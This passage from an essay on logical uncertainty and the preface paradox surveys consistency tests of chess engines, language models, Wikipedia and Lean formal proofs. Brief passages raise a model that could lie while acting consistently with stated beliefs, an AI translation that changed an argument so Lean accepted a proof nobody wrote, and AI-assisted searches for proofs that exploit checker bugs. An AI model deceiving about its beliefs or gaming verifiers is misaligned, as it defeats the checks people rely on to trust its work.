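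In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer judge an agent's choices directly. The agent faces a series of decisions, and in each one it chooses an option and estimates the reward. Hypotheses are efficient programs that recommend options and predict the rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must keep testing hypotheses that predict more than it expects to get, and follow those whose recommendations earn at least the reward predicted. In the long run, the agent's own estimates must not exceed the rewards it receives.

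Suppose that each day the agent can take either 15 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if a new, distant digit of π is a 7. According to one hypothesis, the ticket is the better choice and is worth 90 cents. The agent tests this hypothesis by taking the ticket repeatedly. It receives an average of about 10 cents per ticket, so it stops relying on the hypothesis and ends up taking the 15 cents nearly every day. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents learn to value tickets of this kind at their average payout.

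This standard doesn't require credences in every sentence. An author deciding whether to plan for a page of corrections could satisfy it by learning from experience how often such pages prove worthwhile, without estimating the chance that all her statements are true. But the agent learns only from the rewards of options it has tried, whereas a proof can settle the value of many shares at once. The standard's guarantees also concern the long run, so the agent may choose badly any finite number of times.

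### What no computable reasoner can have

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no computer, however powerful, could avoid these compromises and have coherent credences in all of arithmetic. They were looking for a way to assign probabilities that meets two demands Hilary Putnam had made. The language should be rich enough for science, so it should at least include arithmetic, and people should have some access to the probabilities, ideally by computing them.

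They first consider credences that obey the laws of probability and equal 1 for every *truth* of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If a formula could define these credences, another could pick out the truths as the sentences with credence 1. So no formula can define them, and therefore no program can compute them.

A natural-looking condition on credences leads to the same problem. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that the credence in "some number has this property" should be the limit, as n grows, of the credences in "one of the first n numbers has it". Mercier and colleagues prove that anyone who accepts this condition and is certain of every theorem must also be certain of every arithmetical truth. Logical inductors violate the condition. They come to trust that no proof of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols reaches a contradiction,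 and then the same for any longer length, but they never become certain that no proof of any length does.

Mercier and colleagues therefore drop Gaifman's condition and require credence 1 only for every *theorem* of the usual axioms. Some credences of this kind are *computable in the limit*, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on each of them. But no program can compute them outright. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

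1. Suppose a program computes coherent credences in all sentences of arithmetic and gives every theorem credence 1.
2. Take the sentences one by one. Choose the first sentence or its negation, whichever the program shows to have a credence above 0. At least one must.
3. For each later sentence, again choose it or its negation so that the conjunction of all the choices so far has a credence above 0. This is always possible, because the credences of the two resulting conjunctions add up to the credence of the previous one.
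4. The choices never contradict the axioms, because a conjunction that did would have credence 0.
5. So a program could produce a consistent list that contains every theorem and either affirms or denies every sentence of arithmetic.
6. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do this.

This result holds for any computable reasoner, whatever its speed and memory. Such a reasoner must leave some sentences without a credence, be less than certain of some theorem, or break another law of probability. A program computes a logical inductor's prices for each day, so the prices are incoherent every day, and only the limits they converge to are coherent.

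The theorem concerns credences in all sentences at once and does not apply to a single book. For any 200 arithmetical statements, some short program prints a coherent list of credences, because it could simply contain the right list. The reasoner's difficulty is finding that program in time. A more capable finite reasoner can thus be coherent about more subjects than a person can, but not about the whole of arithmetic.

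Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between omniscience and complete ignorance of logic. For instance, one could require only that a reasoner be certain of B once it has learned both A and that A implies B. This would return them to a position close to Hacking's and Garber's.

### Guarantees without a date

Mercier and colleagues argue that credences computable only in the limit are useless to finite beings. A finite reasoner never knows how close its current estimate is to the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Scientists rely on statistical results about very large samples, but they usually know how quickly the error shrinks as a sample grows, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for these credences.

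A stronger version of this objection applies to the criterion for logical inductors. If any finite record of prices, however absurd, is followed by the later prices of a real logical inductor, the whole series is also a logical inductor, because it differs from the real one on only finitely many days. So nothing that a reasoner believes in a finite lifetime can violate the criterion.

The theorems about pricing statements early are a partial answer. They concern the price of the nth statement on day n, not only its eventual price, so a reasoner can benefit from them long before the statements are proved. But they hold only from some unspecified day onwards.

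For the algorithm, unlike the criterion, one can calculate roughly how long it might take to correct a mistake. Suppose the trader that sells overpriced conjunctions is 100th on the list. With a budget of a dollar, its share in the firm is 1/2¹⁰¹. The firm can gain at most a dollar, and its other traders can lose at most $2 between them, so the 100th trader can gain at most 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars. At half a cent a day, it would reach that limit after about 1.5 × 10³³ days. Other traders might correct the mistake much sooner, but this guarantee has no practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

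The objection therefore succeeds if the criterion is meant to test anyone's present beliefs. The criterion is more useful for judging a method of forming credences, and it shows that a computable method can correct every mistake that an efficient trader could otherwise exploit forever.

MacFie proposes a standard that can also apply to finite performance. It compares programs by their average penalty, given a fixed limit on computing resources and a fixed distribution of questions. The penalty might be a credence's squared distance from the truth. Over many distant digits of π, a program that always gives "this digit is a 7" a credence of 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.09. The average penalty is 0.25 for a program that always gives 0.5, and 0.73 for one that always gives 0.9.

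This standard needs a reasonable choice of questions. A single question can't test a method, because someone could write the right answer into the program. Judging programs by the worst possible questions doesn't help either, since a program that can't solve the problem exactly would then do best to answer 0.5 every time. So the result depends on which questions people think a reasoner is likely to face, and they may disagree about that.

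We can still use it to assess an author after a reasonable number of books. Suppose she has published 100 books of 200 statements each, and 13 of them contain no errors. Her average penalty would be about 0.11 if she had given each book a credence of 0.13 of being entirely true, and about 0.85 if she had given each a credence of 0.99. A more capable reasoner would have to meet a stricter standard. With more computing time, the best available programs could find some of the errors before publication, so a credence of 0.13 for every book would no longer be good enough.

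## Tests of machine reasoners and machine checks of large bodies of claims

Computers already outperform people at some kinds of reasoning, so researchers can observe whether greater ability brings consistency. Computers can also check collections of claims that nobody could read in a lifetime, which tests the prediction that those collections contain errors.

### A chess engine that disagrees with itself

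Few people can judge the value of a difficult chess position, but anyone who knows the rules can see that certain positions must have the same value. For example, rotating the board by 90 degrees doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used equivalences like this to test Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person.

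Leela assigns each position a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues compared values that ought to agree, before and after rotating or reflecting the board, playing the engine's recommended move, playing the only legal move, or exchanging the two sides' positions. The table shows how often the two values differed by more than a given amount.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
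|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

Leela's values for rotated and reflected boards differed by more than 0.5, half the distance between a draw and a certain win, in about 180 of the 200,000 cases. Such mistakes can lose games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate.

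More computation reduces failures, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues let the engine search eight times as much before answering, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, making failures a thousand times rarer would take roughly 2,000 to 480,000 times as much search. A program designed to look for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

A reasoner can find each of these conflicts by comparing just two positions, so a small working memory doesn't explain them. Leela never has to value a board and its rotation in the same game. A programmer could remove this disagreement by averaging the engine's values over all eight orientations of the board, though the average might still be wrong. A large gap between two values that should match proves that at least one is wrong. But an engine that valued every position at 0 would pass all four tests, so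 agreement between two values doesn't show that either is right.

Someone who relied on Leela's judgement of each position could still have believed, correctly, that some of its judgements were badly wrong. They could keep this preface belief after the test, because the failures don't show which of the two values is mistaken, and nobody has tested more than a tiny fraction of possible positions.

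### Seven language models and a law of probability

Language models answer questions in ordinary language, so they can be tested on many more subjects than chess. Suppose several newspapers have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and a reasoner has a credence of 0.258 that a particular one is careful rather than careless. The reasoner's credence that the plant will close is 0.114 given that this newspaper is careful, and 0.374 given that it is careless. By the *law of total probability*, its overall credence that the plant will close should be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

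Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven recent models obey this law. He gave each model the same 1,590 prompts and asked for every probability in a separate conversation, so the model could not see its other answers. Some items gave all the relevant numbers, while others used only words such as "usually". He then compared each model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers.

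Potash measured the gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three wordings to estimate how much of the gap persists when the wording changes. The last column of the table counts tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates as it reasons.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
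|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 1,100 |

An asterisk marks a persistent gap whose 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero. The persistent gap can exceed the average one because it gives more weight to large gaps and comes from a smaller set of questions. The two most coherent models were off by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap. GLM's came mostly from its sensitivity to wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it, but asking Gemini again would not remove its persistent gap.

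The models did almost perfectly on simple calculations when given all the numbers. They did worst when the evidence was verbal and the claim was a conjunction of several others, where Haiku's average gap reached 0.80. A model could also fail to combine correct answers into a correct conclusion. In one item about 300 batteries, DeepSeek had to estimate what fraction would keep their capacity if technicians charged all of them slowly. It answered 0.6735, the rate among batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, although most of those came from the better production line. Its answers about each production line were exactly right and implied the correct figure, 0.605.

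Incoherence was a useful warning of error. In every model, larger gaps between the direct and implied answers went with less accurate direct answers, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Where the gap exceeded 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as where it was 0.1 or less. Part of this is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap could not be used to tell which answer was worse. Gemini's direct answers tended to be worse than its implied ones, while the reverse was usually true for Haiku and DeepSeek.

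Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, though this comparison also reflects differences in how companies trained their models. It is fairer to compare one model's answers to the same question in three wordings, and these were neither more nor less coherent when the wording prompted more reasoning. This is probably because thinking longer about one question is different from considering several together. People answered questions about whales more consistently when they had the relevant facts in mind first. Potash gave the models no chance to consider their answers together, so his results don't show whether they would have repaired them.

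Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites one study in which models that reasoned more followed the rules of rational preference more closely, and another in which models made substantially inconsistent forecasts even after extended reasoning.

### Less confident of the easier question

A person who isn't sure who directed *Jaws* should be at least as confident about where Steven Spielberg was born as about where the director of *Jaws* was born. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* with pairs of questions in which the easier one included a fact that the model had to find for itself in the harder one. On 31 per cent of the pairs, the model was more confident of its answer to the harder question.

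The 31 per cent figure describes one open model with 30 billion parameters. Matta and colleagues measured its confidence by asking each question 16 times and counting how many answers agreed. Chance alone can make these counts differ. If a model gave its most common answer 70 per cent of the time to both questions in a pair, 16 samples of each would show more agreement on the harder question about 42 per cent of the time. Matta and colleagues found that taking more samples did not reduce a different inconsistency, between equivalent wordings, but this doesn't tell us how much of the 31 per cent is due to chance.

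When the same model was asked to state its confidence, the rate of violations fell to 4.9 per cent. The rate fell because nearly all the stated confidences were close to 1, which left little room for one to exceed another, and not because the model had become more coherent. Its stated confidences in different answers to the same question should have added up to 1, but their sum was off by about 5 on average, because the model gave confidences close to 1 to several answers that could not all be right.

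### How well a belief survives other beliefs

A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but its belief about Oslo would be more fragile if it also treated "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures this difference by adapting Leitgeb's idea that a belief should remain probable after one learns anything compatible with it. The measure is the proportion of the model's unrejected claims that, if learned, would leave the belief above the threshold for belief.

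Researchers tested 12 open models on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Rather than ask for probabilities, they trained a classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a sentence as true, false or neither, and applied it to sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is another claim. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, surviving about 88 per cent of the other claims in a typical model, compared with 74 per cent for words and 71 per cent for medicines. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

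At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs of claims were exactly coherent, meaning that their values satisfied all the laws of the study's three-valued probability theory. Yet the typical adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was only 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. Under an all-or-nothing standard, nearly all of these pairs would fail, even though most were close to coherent.

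Dies and colleagues then matched beliefs that had equal support but different stability, and a simulated user objected to each belief three times. Confidence in the less stable beliefs changed more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because the difference was clearly positive in only 11 combinations and clearly negative in one.

### Whether the answers are beliefs

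According to Matta and colleagues, when a model's answers violate the laws of probability, this shows only that its beliefs are incoherent or that they were measured inaccurately. The values that Dies and colleagues obtained also depend partly on the classifier. It is even unclear what counts as one reasoner, since the same model can play a cautious weather forecaster in one conversation and a reckless gambler in the next. Andrews therefore recommends testing coherence within a fixed role.

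One mark of a belief is that it guides action. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, then asked them in a separate conversation to diagnose the patient or decline to. They reasoned that if the stated probability is what the model really believes, it should meet two conditions:

1. It should contain everything the model knows that bears on the diagnosis. Once we know the stated probability, the model's decision should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill.
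2. As the probability rises, the model's decisions should shift towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill.

They applied these tests to four models or settings on four diagnostic tasks. The first condition failed in all 16 combinations, so the models' decisions contained information that their stated probabilities left out, though usually not much. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. The second condition clearly failed in only one combination.

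According to Yamin and colleagues, passing both tests would show only that a model's behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent with the beliefs the model states. It would not prove that the model holds those beliefs, because a sufficiently sophisticated liar could behave the same way. A belief can also be sincere without being coherent, and models that did well on these tests did not necessarily obey the laws of probability more closely.

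Stated probabilities are useful but imperfect evidence of what guides a model. Elga and Rayo's tables, which list different credences for different situations, could describe a model that uses one probability when it reports and another when it acts. If the model's answers are not beliefs, their inconsistency is still evidence of error for anyone who relies on them, though it is not a failure of rational belief.

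### Contradictions across Wikipedia

No one has read all of Wikipedia. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Sina Semnani and colleagues at Stanford University estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of the facts in the English edition contradict another fact there.

Researchers took a random sample of facts from an encyclopedia and used a language model to search the rest of it for passages that might conflict with each one. People then judged the possible conflicts. The resulting figure for contradictions is a minimum because the search can miss some. Human judgement was necessary because the best fully automatic system, given one inconsistent and one consistent fact, would rate the inconsistent one as more suspicious only about 75 per cent of the time.

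If contradicted facts occurred independently, an article of 50 facts would have about an 81 per cent chance of containing at least one. The share of facts that are false could be higher or lower than 3.3 per cent, because a false claim that appears only once might contradict nothing, while one wrong date could contradict correct dates in ten other articles. The misdated treaty in Anna's history book is a false claim of the first kind, and a search for contradictions would not find it if every article relied on the same document.

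The belief that Wikipedia contains at least one false claim was therefore right before the survey and would still be right if editors repaired every contradiction in the sample. The survey helps editors locate errors. If two articles give different birth dates for the same person, an editor knows which two claims to check.

### A proof of 15,000 pages

Finding no contradictions doesn't prove that a collection of claims is consistent. When the claims have proofs, mathematicians can test them more rigorously with a program called Lean, which checks proofs written in a precise formal language. Lean accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results.

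*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups into the language of the theorem prover Lean. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that an earlier formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people 20 working years and about 500,000 lines.

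The translation exposed many errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. Axiom also counted 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record that it had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved it by another route.

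So a mathematician who accepted each published argument but expected a mistake somewhere would have been right. The 34 deviations amount to about one every 440 pages. If they had occurred at random at that rate, a 300-page book would have had a roughly even chance of containing none, and the whole proof a chance of about 2 in 10¹⁵. This is only a rough guide, because a deviation need not be a false statement.

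The classification turned out to be true, although the written proof depended on some faulty steps that could be repaired. A gap in a proof often can be repaired without changing the result, so adding up the chances of error in every step gives only an upper limit on the chance that the conclusion is false. Mathematicians could therefore reasonably expect errors in the proof and still be confident of the theorem.

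Lean also made the test far easier than a search for contradictions. The project contains about 2.05 million definitions and theorems, far too many to test in groups of six, but Lean checks them one at a time. If its axioms are consistent and the checker works, results that follow from those axioms must be consistent with one another, so no one has to hold them all in mind. A historian can't use this method, because no set of axioms implies the dates of treaties.

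Formal checks don't always uncover mistakes in older work. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026), AI agents compared parts of another huge Lean proof with the papers behind it. They found many differences in wording and generality, but none that established an error in the papers. The comparison covered only selected results, so it is weak evidence that the other results contain no errors.

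### Doubts that remain after the check

Lean checks that a statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that it is the intended statement. An example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and has no correct proof. A similar slip might instead produce a true statement that is much weaker than the author intended.

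The statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. As of November 2026, Xena had not found anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of these 26 groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a proof of a badly garbled classification would probably have failed. A mathematician can therefore still doubt the result, but she now has to read about 5,600 lines instead of 15,000 pages to check it.

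The check also doesn't show that the original articles are correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system can change an argument while translating it, so that Lean accepts a proof that nobody wrote on paper. They show that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. Axiom also took a new route to the Unbalanced Group Theorem, but declared it openly. The preface belief that the old articles contain an error somewhere is therefore better supported than before, even though the theorem now has a complete proof.

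Finally, the checker might be wrong. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because of a bug in its *kernel*, the small program that makes the final check of every proof. A second, independently written checker called nanoda accepted it too.

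Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, replies that the false proof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in the independent checker nanoda, and that nanoda's had been fixed a week before Lean's was reported. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Independent checks are therefore worth having, but one can't simply multiply their failure rates. If two checkers each accepted one false proof in 1,000 and failed independently, only one in a million would get past both. That calculation doesn't hold when someone searches for a proof that exploits bugs in both.

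AI has made such searches easier. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief surge in bugs found in proof checkers that year, although Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked. There are now 36 checkers for Lean. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, and mathematicians used it in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

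De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof itself assumes the consistency of a version of set theory and was checked by Lean's official kernel. A bug in the software that turns Con-leche's code into a running program could also make it fail, so Breitner used AI to translate Con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same method. A false proof would now have to get past both versions, which rely on different software to run.
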